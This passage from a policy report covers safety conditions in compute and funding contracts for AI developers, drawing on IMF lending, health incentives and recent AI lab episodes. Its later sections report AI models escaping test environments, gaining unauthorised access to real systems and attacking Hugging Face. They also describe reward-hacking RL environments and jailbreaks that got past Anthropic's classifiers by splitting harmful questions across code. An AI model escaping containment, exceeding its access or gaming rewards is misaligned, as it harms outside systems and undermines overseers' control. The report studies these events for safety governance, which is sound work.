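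An association of AI developers would have the same weakness as Responsible Care if members could ignore its standards and keep the label. Cloud companies and insurers could give the association something closer to INPO's power by dealing only with members in good standing. They would also have to make sure it didn't use that power to shut out new competitors.

### Why important recipients get off lightly

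When a government misses the targets attached to an IMF loan, the IMF usually suspends the next payment automatically. One survey by IMF researchers found that 70 per cent of IMF programmes in the 1990s were interrupted for non-compliance. But the IMF's executive board, where the largest donor countries have the most influence, must then approve any new payments and can relax the conditions first.

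Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to examine how long these suspensions lasted. Countries with powerful patrons got their money back much sooner:

- The best estimate for the country that received the least American aid was a suspension of almost 24 months, compared with less than six for the country that received the most.
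- Belonging to the CFA franc zone, a currency area backed by France, shortened a suspension by almost 17 months.
- Belonging to the Commonwealth, which Britain promotes, shortened it by about a year, although the true figure could be anywhere from two weeks to two years.

The measures that formally determine compliance, such as inflation and central bank reserves, did little to explain how long a suspension lasted. Stone found that well-connected governments had their programmes suspended more often, because they broke their conditions more often. They apparently expected the punishment to be short. This suggests that their suspensions were not shorter simply because they were better at correcting their policies.

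The length of a suspension can determine whether a safety condition works. Suppose the start-up's $300 million loss is spread evenly over a five-year contract, so that each month without chips costs it $5 million. The cloud company discovers half of all breaches and suspends the start-up after nine in ten of those. With a suspension of 24 months, skipping the tests has an expected cost of:

0.5 × 0.9 × 24 × $5 million = $54 million

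That is more than the $40 million cost of testing. If the suspension lasts six months, its expected cost is only $13.5 million, so the start-up skips the tests. The suspension has to last about 18 months to make testing worthwhile.

Nobody has comparable data on compute contracts, but it is reasonable to infer that a cloud company would treat its largest customer like a well-connected borrower, since it would lose the most revenue by suspending that customer. Size may not be the main reason for leniency, though. Stone found that the length of a country's suspension depended on its ties to the governments that control the IMF, and he found no link to its quota, which reflects the size of its economy. By analogy, a cloud company may be most lenient towards a developer in which it owns shares, as Amazon does in Anthropic.

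A contract that makes suspension automatic should therefore also state what the developer has to do to regain access to the chips, such as passing the test it missed and a second one that an outsider chooses. Otherwise the cloud company could suspend its best customer and restore access days later in return for a vague promise.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

The clearest case of a large cloud company enforcing its terms against an important customer began on 6 August 2025, when the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from the mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company announced a review nine days after the report.

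Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a published message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages without opening the customer's files. He said the review had found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft said on 25 September that it had disabled specified subscriptions, and *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Khaleej Times, 2025) confirms the date. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

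Microsoft acted 50 days after the *Guardian*'s first article appeared. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* relays the newspaper's report that the unit seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment, and the report did not confirm that the transfer took place. If it did, losing Microsoft as a supplier inconvenienced the unit but did not deprive it of the recordings.

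Microsoft could confirm part of the story from its own records, but it needed journalists to tell it where to look. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A cloud company investigating a developer would have the same difficulty. A developer that knew about the investigation could also copy its models to another provider while the cloud company was still reviewing billing records. The Alliance prevented this kind of switching among its own members by suspending a factory from all of them at once. Cloud companies could do the same only if competition law allowed it.

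Microsoft was enforcing a limit on use, not a safety practice. A company may also find it easier to act when the alleged conduct has caused a public scandal than when a developer has quietly skipped a test and nobody has been hurt.

### What sudden withdrawal does to other people

Cutting off a developer also cuts off the people who rely on its models. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, an opinion article from November 2026, notes that around half of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service have access to AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. Losing such a tool overnight could delay diagnoses. Switching suppliers takes time, because a hospital may be able to export its data but not the model, and may have to test a replacement before using it on patients.

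The article is about providers that run out of money, but customers of a developer that loses its chips would face much the same problem. When the British cloud company UKCloud went into liquidation in October 2022, the government provided £20 million in working capital to keep its services running. By February 2023 the customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services. When the American data-centre operator Cyxtera entered bankruptcy protection in 2023, lenders committed up to $200 million, and the company said its platform kept running normally. Both companies needed money and time to protect their customers.

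A threat is also less believable when carrying it out would harm outsiders. A start-up that supplies hospitals can expect them to plead on its behalf, and a cloud company will not want to be blamed for a delayed cancer diagnosis. The cloud company can avoid this by first restricting only the chips that the start-up uses for training and research, not those that run its existing products. That can still be a heavy penalty for a developer like Anthropic, which uses most of its compute for research and development.

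This order is wrong if the product itself is the danger. If a released model is breaking into other companies' networks, the provider should be able to stop that model at once. The provider should keep the developer's other products running if it can do so safely.

### Graduated responses

A safety condition, like a loan covenant, can have several penalties short of termination. The table shows one possible sequence for a start-up that misses a required test. The periods are illustrative, and a designer should adjust them to how long the test takes.

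| Step | What triggers it | What the cloud company does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Evidence of a missed test | States which test is missing and what proof it will accept | Everything, but the start-up may not release the untested model |
| Cure period | Notice | Gives the start-up 30 days to complete the test | As above |
| Capacity cap | No valid test after 30 days | Blocks new training runs and reduces research capacity | Existing products |
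| Suspension | No valid test after another 60 days, or immediate danger | Stops all training and any product that the evaluator considers unsafe | Products that the evaluator has cleared |
| Termination | Refusal to comply, or repeated suspensions | Ends the contract and gives the start-up's customers 90 days to move | Cleared products during those 90 days |

Each enforcement step should follow automatically unless an arbiter stops it. Mild early steps make the condition fairer to a start-up that missed a deadline by accident.

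The cure period has a flaw, however. A start-up could skip every test and run one only after the company noticed. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, its expected cost would be half of $40 million, or $20 million, so it would save money by waiting to be caught. To remove that advantage, the company has to add a penalty of X for a breach that the start-up later corrects:

0.5 × ($40 million + X) ≥ $40 million

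X must be at least $40 million, or eight months without chips in the earlier example. That penalty would be harsh for an honest mistake, so the contract could forgive one late test a year if the start-up reported it before anyone else found out, and apply the full penalty to breaches it concealed.

Some breaches also cannot be cured. Testing a model a month after publicly releasing its weights cannot undo the release. For those breaches, the contract should skip the first two steps.

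### Who decides disputes

A start-up accused of skipping a test may say that it ran an equivalent one, or that the cloud company is inventing a breach to get its chips back. King and Lenox thought that penalties might have to come from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to investigate it. For a compute contract, that suggests using a technical evaluator to decide whether the test was adequate and an arbiter to decide whether the contract allowed the penalty. The ban on dismissing an evaluator should protect the arbiter too, and bind the cloud company as well as the developer.

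Because arbitration can take months and a dangerous model can do its damage in a day, the cloud company should be able to suspend a model in an emergency before the arbiter rules, provided that the arbiter reviews the decision within, say, three days. If the arbiter finds the evidence too weak, the company would restore access to the chips and refund the lost time. It should owe more only if it acted in bad faith, because fear of a huge claim for lost revenue could stop it from acting in a real emergency.

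An arbiter is little use if neither side brings a case. A cloud company that wants to keep its customer and a developer that wants to keep its chips can both be happy to ignore a breach. The Accord addressed this by letting a third party, the unions, bring claims against buyers. The unions brought claims against two brands, which settled. A compute contract could give a similar right to a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or to an insurer that would have to pay for the damage. Whoever holds the right would need to see the evaluators' findings, so the developer would have to agree in the contract to share them.

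Arbitration is usually private, which protects trade secrets but also hides penalties from the cloud company's other customers, who would go on believing that the company never punished anyone. The contract could require the arbiter to publish a short ruling that names the breach and the penalty but omits the technical details.

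## How conditions displace other priorities: evidence from health, aid and research funding

A recipient that complies with a condition has to find the money and staff to do so. In the running example, testing costs the start-up $40 million, including the cost of delays to its other work, and strict enforcement makes it bear the full amount. Conditions can displace other goals in four ways.

| Channel | What the recipient gives up | Example |
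|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending on other goals | A government cuts its health budget to meet a lender's limit on total spending |
| Staff time | Work that staff would have done instead of proving compliance | A scientist writes reports for a funder instead of running experiments |
| Attention | Tasks that nobody measures | A doctor records which patients smoke and puts off other checks |
| Pricing out | Access itself, if the recipient is too small to afford the fixed costs | A small university cannot spare the staff to apply for a certificate that a funder requires |

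Designers should distinguish between the ways conditions displace other priorities, because they need different remedies. If a provider pays for an audit, for example, the recipient saves money but may still neglect whatever the auditor doesn't check.

Pricing out happens mostly because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. An evaluation that costs $1 million takes 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion budget but 10 per cent of a $10 million one. Direct evidence is scarce because small recipients that never apply leave no record of why, so the studies below mostly concern the other three channels.

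### When measured work crowds out the rest

The standard theory of displaced attention comes from two economists, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill pupils for the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The model shows when the critics are right:

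1. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and creative thinking, which it cannot.
2. The teacher does some of both without a bonus, out of interest or professional pride.
3. The school adds a bonus for better test scores.
4. The teacher spends more time on basic skills, until another hour is no longer worth the bonus.
5. If that leaves the teacher with less time or energy for creative thinking, pupils get less of it.

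The best size for the bonus depends on how strongly the tasks compete. If the school can measure basic skills accurately, the model's solution reduces to:

a = B₁ − k × B₂

Here a is the reward for an extra hour on the measured task, B₁ is the value of that hour, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and k is the number of hours lost from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one.

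Suppose the start-up's cloud company can measure safety testing but not the everyday work of protecting the model from theft. An extra hour of testing prevents $100 of expected harm, and an extra hour of security work prevents $150. If each hour of testing takes half an hour from security work, the best reward is $100 − 0.5 × $150 = $25 an hour. If it takes a full hour, the same formula gives −$50, so the cloud company would do better not to reward testing.

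Work on one task can also help with the other. To run its tests, the start-up might build an isolated computing environment that also makes the model harder to steal. If each hour of testing then leads to an extra 12 minutes of useful security work, k is −0.2 and the best reward rises to $130. Some conditions seem to displace little. In Boudreau's experiment, Bangladeshi factories strengthened their safety committees without any clear loss of productivity.

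Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways to protect unmeasured work when it competes with measured work. An employer can restrict other activities that take up a worker's time, or give the measured tasks to one person and the unmeasured tasks to another. For example, the start-up could keep its security engineers off the testing team, though this would fail if managers moved them there whenever a test was late.

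Because of its second step, the model applies only to recipients that were already doing something useful without a reward. A careless developer that neither tests nor protects its models has no good security work to lose, so the risk of displacement falls on conscientious developers, which have a great deal of it to lose.

### British family doctors and unrewarded care

In 2004 the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework began linking up to a quarter of family doctors' income to their performance on 146 indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients whose blood pressure they had recorded. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) tested whether doctors neglected care outside the scheme. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 rewarded activities and 19 unrewarded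 ones. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years before the scheme and compared that projection with what doctors did after it began.

| Compared with the earlier trend | 23 rewarded activities | 19 unrewarded activities |
|---|---|---|
| First year: clearly better | 22 | 4 |
| First year: clearly worse | 0 | 4 |
| Third year: clearly better | 14 | 2 |
| Third year: clearly worse | 6 | 11 |

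The largest gains came from the simple task of recording whether patients smoked. Practices had up-to-date smoking records for 35 per cent of their stroke patients two years before the payments began, and for 86 per cent in the first year of payments. Some doctors may have asked about smoking all along and only started writing down the answer.

Unrewarded care mostly kept improving, but more slowly. For example, practices recorded cholesterol for 31 per cent of patients with narrowed leg arteries in 2002–03 and 54 per cent in 2006–07. On the earlier trend, they would have reached 64 per cent. Across all the unrewarded measurements, such as blood tests and weight checks, practices finished 5.6 percentage points below the trend.

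The payments may not have caused that shortfall. They started everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no unpaid practices for comparison and had to assume that earlier trends would have continued without the payments. Six of the rewarded activities also fell below their trends, which suggests that some of the projections were too optimistic. The timing doesn't quite fit the theory either. Doctors had the strongest reason to switch their attention in the first year, before most practices had reached the level that earned the maximum payment, but unrewarded care fell behind only later. Practices may have needed time to reorganise around the targets, or they may have run out of easy improvements.

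*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of the scheme. After three years, the typical rewarded activity was only 0.7 percentage points above its earlier trend, and the typical unrewarded one was 1.9 points below. The second figure comes entirely from Doran and colleagues' data, so it does not independently confirm their result. But the review also cites a survey in which patients reported slightly less continuity of care, and interviews in which practice staff said the targets drew attention away from patients' own concerns.

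Some care outside the scheme improved. Practices paid to record risk factors in one group of patients sometimes recorded them more often in other groups too, much as Tanzanian clinics improved on many outcomes that their scheme didn't reward. A practice that sets up a computer reminder for one kind of patient can easily extend it to others.

Rewarded care also depended on continued payment. Three years after the government stopped paying for 31 indicators, recorded performance on the typical indicator was 12.8 points lower than expected. A provider that displaces other work to start a safety practice may therefore lose the practice too once the condition ends.

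### Loan conditions and health budgets in West Africa

Conditions can also divert money from budgets that nobody intended them to affect. IMF loans often require a government to reduce its deficit or limit what it pays public employees. Doctors and nurses are public employees in many countries, so a limit on the wage bill can restrict how many of them the government hires.

Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of IMF conditionality on government health expenditure*, examined 16 West African countries between 1995 and 2014. According to the University of Cambridge (2017), they collected 8,344 reforms from the loan documents. Each additional binding condition was associated with a 0.248 per cent fall in government health spending per person. By this estimate, 20 binding conditions would reduce health spending by about 5 per cent, although the true figure could be from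 1 to 9 per cent. According to the loan documents, the cuts happened because governments had less to invest in health, could not hire enough staff and had trouble spending the money they had budgeted.

According to *NGOs, austerity, and universal health coverage in Mozambique*, health aid to the country quadrupled between 2005 and 2010, while Ivo Garrido was health minister, but the finance ministry usually rejected his requests for more money for the national health service. Most of the new aid went to American charities and contractors, partly because IMF conditions capped public budgets. The cap therefore affected who provided care as well as how much the government spent.

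Critics of this research point out that governments borrow from the IMF when they are already in trouble and might have cut health spending anyway. Stubbs and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions and for differences between borrowers and other countries, but no adjustment can fully establish what a country in crisis would have done without a loan. Research by IMF staff has generally found that IMF programmes protect or increase health spending. The IMF has an interest in that result, though some independent researchers have also found no harm.

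The broadest recent study, Federspiel and Borghi's *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (2026), found no link between IMF conditions and health spending in 105 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2019. In one version of their model, taking part in an IMF programme lowered the government's share of health spending by 1.13 percentage points, but the number of conditions made no difference. The study counted conditions regardless of content, giving a rule on bank supervision the same weight as a limit on hiring nurses, so it could easily have missed the effect of a harmful condition.

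The two studies can both be right, since some kinds of condition may have constrained health budgets in West Africa while the average condition elsewhere did not. The content of a condition is therefore a better warning sign for designers than the number of conditions, and limits on total spending or staffing deserve the most suspicion.

One remedy is to protect the threatened budget. *Financing the transition*, a 2026 paper on disease control, recommends that IMF programmes include a minimum level of health spending. The IMF already sets minimums for social spending in general. Federspiel and Borghi doubt that these raise health spending overall, and suggest a separate minimum for health. A broad minimum lets a government cut spending on clinics and still comply by spending more on something else in the same category.

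### Health aid that replaces a government's own money

A donor can require a government to spend aid on health, but the government can then spend less of its own money on health, which economists call fungibility. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in 2010, using data from 1995 to 2006. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) reports their finding that each additional dollar of health aid reduced domestic government spending on health by at least 43 cents. At that rate, a $100 million grant would raise total health spending by no more than $57 million, even if the government spent the whole grant on clinics as promised.

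In May 2012 Batniji and Bendavid published a reanalysis which concluded that outliers and questionable data had strongly influenced the estimate. They soon found that their statistical model had wrongly ignored lasting differences between countries, and that the correct model produced an effect similar in size to the original (*Retraction*, 2012). They withdrew the reanalysis but continued to question the evidence. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013), Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, including Lu, defended the finding of displacement and also called for better data. Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because donors may give more to governments whose own health budgets are already shrinking.

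Federspiel and Borghi also found displacement, but called it modest. When health aid paid through the government rose by 1 per cent, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026 per cent the following year, relative to the size of the economy. At the average levels in their data, that is a fall of about 16 cents for each extra dollar of aid. But their model lets budgets adjust gradually, so a permanent increase in aid would eventually displace roughly 50 cents per dollar, close to the lower figure from 2010. Both conversions are rough, and the effect disappeared when they measured spending per person instead.

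No such displacement was found when the aid went to charities or private organisations. A finance ministry can plan around money that passes through its budget, but it may not know about a grant to a charity.

This displacement isn't always harmful. The government may spend the savings on schools, and Federspiel and Borghi found that households also paid slightly less for care when health aid rose. But a donor that counts the clinics it has financed will overstate its effect. The donor can ask the government to maintain its own spending or match the grant. But if several donors demand matching money for their favourite causes, those demands will use up the budget for everything else.

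### How much time researchers spend on requirements

American scientists who receive federal grants have to account for their spending and staff time, and many need approval for experiments on people or animals. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce this work, has repeatedly surveyed scientists about it. The partnership invited 23,325 lead researchers to take the first survey, and about 6,000 replied (Rockwell, 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). More than 13,000 people responded to its *2012 FDP Faculty Workload Survey*.

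Researchers in both surveys said that requirements took up 42.3 per cent of their research time, according to the National Academies. At that rate, a scientist with 30 hours a week for a federally funded project would spend almost 13 of them on requirements. Stuart Buck of the Good Science Project writes that the most common burdens in 2012 were project finances, personnel and reports on how staff had divided their time. He complains that nothing the government did between the surveys made a noticeable difference. In a later survey, the share at Virginia Commonwealth University was 44.6 per cent, which VCU (2020), a presentation from the university, described as comparable to the overall figure.

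These numbers probably overstate what the conditions displaced. Only about a quarter of the scientists replied to each of the first two surveys, and those with the most paperwork had the most reason to reply. The answers are also estimates from memory. More importantly, the surveys do not show how scientists would have spent the time without the requirements. A careful laboratory would keep accounts and protect its patients anyway, so the requirements displaced only the time spent beyond that.

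A funder that adds a form rarely sees the total paperwork its recipients face. Each agency may ask for only a few hours a year, but a scientist has to satisfy all of them. A provider of compute or capital can find out how much work its condition adds by asking recipients which documents they already produce for others. It can then accept those documents where possible.

### A gender-equality award as a condition for research money

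Athena SWAN combines several of these channels. The British scheme, founded in 2005, gives universities and their departments bronze, silver or gold awards for advancing women's careers in science and medicine. To apply, a department collects data on its staff and students, identifies where women fall behind and writes a plan to address it. A silver award also requires evidence of progress.

At first universities took part mainly for their reputation. In July 2011 Sally Davies, the chief medical officer for England, tied the scheme to funding. She announced that the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), the government's main funder of clinical research, did not expect to shortlist a medical school for its largest grants unless the school held at least a silver award. The grants paid for biomedical research centres, which universities run jointly with hospitals. In the next competition,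 in 2016, 20 centres won a total of £816 million.

This was an entry condition with strong leverage, because no other funder offered a comparable award. Medical schools had about five years' notice and responded by applying for many more Athena SWAN awards.

An application proves only that a school has done the paperwork. In a 2020 *BMJ* article, *Effect of Athena SWAN funding incentives on women's research leadership*, Pavel Ovseiko and colleagues examined whether practice had changed. They found that after the announcement, women held a larger share of the mid-level leadership posts in the research centres than before, and controlled a larger share of the funding that went to people in those posts. Mid-level leaders direct research themes, so they had influence over money and staff.

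That is better evidence than a count of certificates, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. More women were reaching senior posts in medicine anyway, and universities were under other pressure to promote them. The funding rule applied to every medical school that wanted a centre, so there was no similar group of schools without the rule to compare them with. The condition plausibly sped up a change that had already begun, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

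Louise Caffrey and colleagues studied departments at one British university for a 2016 article in *BMJ Open* and found that the scheme had brought about useful changes and given staff a place to raise problems. But women did a disproportionate share of the work of complying, which Caffrey and colleagues warned could hold back their careers. The scheme was meant to advance women, but its committee and data work left them less time for the research that wins promotion. Departments tend to give such work to the people who care about it most, which helps explain the risk, but a study of one university cannot show how common the problem was.

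Universities also complained about the volume of paperwork. An independent review of Athena SWAN, published in March 2020, agreed that the process had become too burdensome and recommended simplifying it. That September the government published a plan to reduce bureaucracy in research and higher education, and the NIHR dropped the requirement for an award. It still expected applicants to show a commitment to equality, but let them choose how.

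The NIHR therefore ended the condition because of the burden of compliance, rather than because anyone had shown that it failed. Departments bore that burden every year, while the benefits took years to appear and were hard to attribute. A provider that wants its safety condition to survive should measure both from the start. It should also ask which of the recipient's staff will do the work, and either pay for their time or require the recipient to count it towards promotion.

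### When financial terms displace safety

Funding can displace safety even when it carries no safety condition, because a company may cut spending on precautions to meet its lenders' demands. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose when the companies had more debt relative to their assets or unexpectedly lost cash, and fell when they unexpectedly gained it. Wardlaw told *Canadian Occupational Safety* that companies short of cash often pay their debts at the expense of claims that are harder to value or that bring benefits only in the long run. For example, a company might delay replacing a worn-out safety guard, which may not injure anyone for years, to avoid the immediate consequences of missing an interest payment.

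These savings can cost even the owners money, since Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value fell substantially as its injury rate rose. They used several methods to separate the effect of money from other differences between companies, and their explanation is more convincing because gains and losses of cash had opposite effects.

Chava and Roberts showed that companies invest less after they breach a loan covenant and their lenders gain the right to intervene. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety also gets worse after such breaches, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders demand. Covenants could be used to enforce safety conditions, but they can make workplaces more dangerous when lenders use them only to protect their money.

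A company can neglect safety because it is short of money or because it is making so much that it doesn't want to stop work. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines as world prices changed. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, because stopping work for a repair meant losing output that was worth more. Injuries fell only when a mine received more cash without a stronger reason to produce.

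A lender that wants to avoid this problem should check its financial terms before it adds a safety condition. If the lender can demand spending cuts after a breach, the contract could exempt the safety budget. If the borrower earns a bonus or a lower interest rate for fast growth, the contract could suspend the growth deadline while the borrower investigates a safety problem.

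## What safety conditions may displace inside AI developers

Nobody appears to have measured what an AI developer gave up because a provider of compute or capital imposed a safety condition. The closest evidence is what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about what they gave up for precautions they chose themselves. A condition requiring similar precautions would make a developer give up a similar amount, or more if an outsider chose measures that suited the developer less well.

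In the running example, the start-up has to find $40 million for its tests. It could take engineers off new product features or cut safety research, especially research that produces no document the provider has asked for, such as a study of why models deceive their testers. If the condition covers only dangerous capabilities, managers may put off work on users' privacy or on discrimination by the model. Researchers may publish less because they have no time to write papers. Small firms and academics can lose too, because a cloud company cannot rent them the chips that a large developer uses for extra monitoring.

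### The falling cost of screening at Anthropic

Anthropic guards Claude with Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that look for attempts to get help with tasks such as making chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, the first version cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude and led it to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations.

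Attackers got around the early classifiers, for example by scattering the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to break but used 50 per cent more compute than the system it replaced. They eventually put a detector that needs very little compute in front of a larger classifier. The detector reads Claude's internal activity and passes only about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the larger classifier.

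The final system cost 3.5 per cent as much as the older one. If the older system added 23.7 per cent to Claude's computation, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add:

0.035 × 23.7 per cent ≈ 0.8 per cent

That is close to Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1 per cent, which *Exstill* reports. The new system was also safer. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. A designer relying on the 2025 figure would have greatly overestimated the lasting overhead, and a contract that specified the 2025 method could have forced the developer to keep the higher overhead.

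These figures leave out staff time. The paper has 29 authors, all from Anthropic, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. A ten-person start-up could not have done this work, although it might be able to use the result.

The computation would mostly have gone to serving customers or doing research, and giving that up seems reasonable if it makes weapons harder to build. The wrongful refusals are more troubling, even though the final system refused only one query in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Some of the wrongful refusals may therefore affect biologists and chemists whose own work protects people.

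### Moving engineers to security

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to protect its models and systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that roughly 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

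Anthropic also spent about a month repairing its reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards for success. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

Most of this effort probably moved from a lower priority to a higher one, because a company can release a delayed feature later but cannot recover a stolen model. Privacy gained staff, despite the fear that security work would crowd it out. The effect of lost products on revenue is unknown. According to Liu's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. It might have been higher with new features. Anthropic says the effort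 took precedence over research where necessary but does not specify which research, so some safety research may have been displaced too.

Anthropic says its security effort also overlooked evaluations, particularly those that outside organisations ran. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times in an evaluation environment of this kind. Nothing suggests that the security effort had drawn staff away from evaluations. But a provider that writes a detailed list of requirements could easily leave out the next weak point, and a developer working through that list would have less time to look for it.

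Anthropic then paused outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking abilities while it tightened the rules. The pause was a sensible precaution, but one safety measure temporarily displaced another.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice interrupted training. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

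On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stronger security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimated the cost of the computing needed to investigate the attack at between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate does not include the cost of the pause.

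The pause had little effect on products at first. Forlini reports that work on customer-facing products continued, and Liu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the pause to affect only later releases. It disrupted frontier research more, including some safety research. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A cloud company that cuts a developer's research capacity as a penalty should also give that work priority, because otherwise the penalty for skipping a safety test could stop other safety research.

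The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several previously unknown ways to do so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. The delay therefore gave OpenAI time to make urgent repairs, one of which also helped people outside the company.

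Permanent monitoring may reduce output more than either pause. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models adds about 20 per cent to the computation it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, a fully monitored workload would lose about 17 per cent of its output (1 − 1/1.2) for as long as the monitoring lasted, whereas a two-week pause takes less than 4 per cent of a year. The loss is smaller when only part of the work needs monitoring, and it could shrink further if OpenAI finds savings like those at Anthropic.

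A pause is also an unreliable measure of what a developer gives up for safety. Liu describes online commenters who suspected that a company could cite safety to explain a training run that was going badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

### When safety work lost

In July 2023 OpenAI created a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

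*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, supported their account by publicly complaining about a shortage of compute, and he wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

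The pledge was also badly defined. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 per cent of the total by July 2026.

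GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic removed this unconditional pledge in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

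In its announcement, Anthropic presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports, external review and a roadmap of safety goals. But Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

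Anthropic still slowed down when it saw a reason to, as it did in April and August. But the decision now depends more on the judgement of managers who also have to keep up with competitors. A compute provider could restore a firm commitment to pause by writing it into a contract, but if the contract bound only one developer, the others could use the pause to get ahead. The pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pledge would then become pressure to drop the contract term. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry.

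### Whether the displaced work matters

Safety conditions are often meant to displace some product work. If a start-up would otherwise release an untested model, the provider wants it to delay the release. An executive's complaint that tests are delaying new features may therefore be only a sign that the condition is working.

But product work can be valuable too, and the money may not come from products at all. Suppose each dollar of required testing prevents $3 of expected harm, while each dollar of the start-up's existing safety work prevents $5. For simplicity, suppose the product work it gives up has no effect on safety. If x is the share of the testing budget that comes from existing safety work, the condition reduces harm only if:

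3 > 5x, or x < 60 per cent

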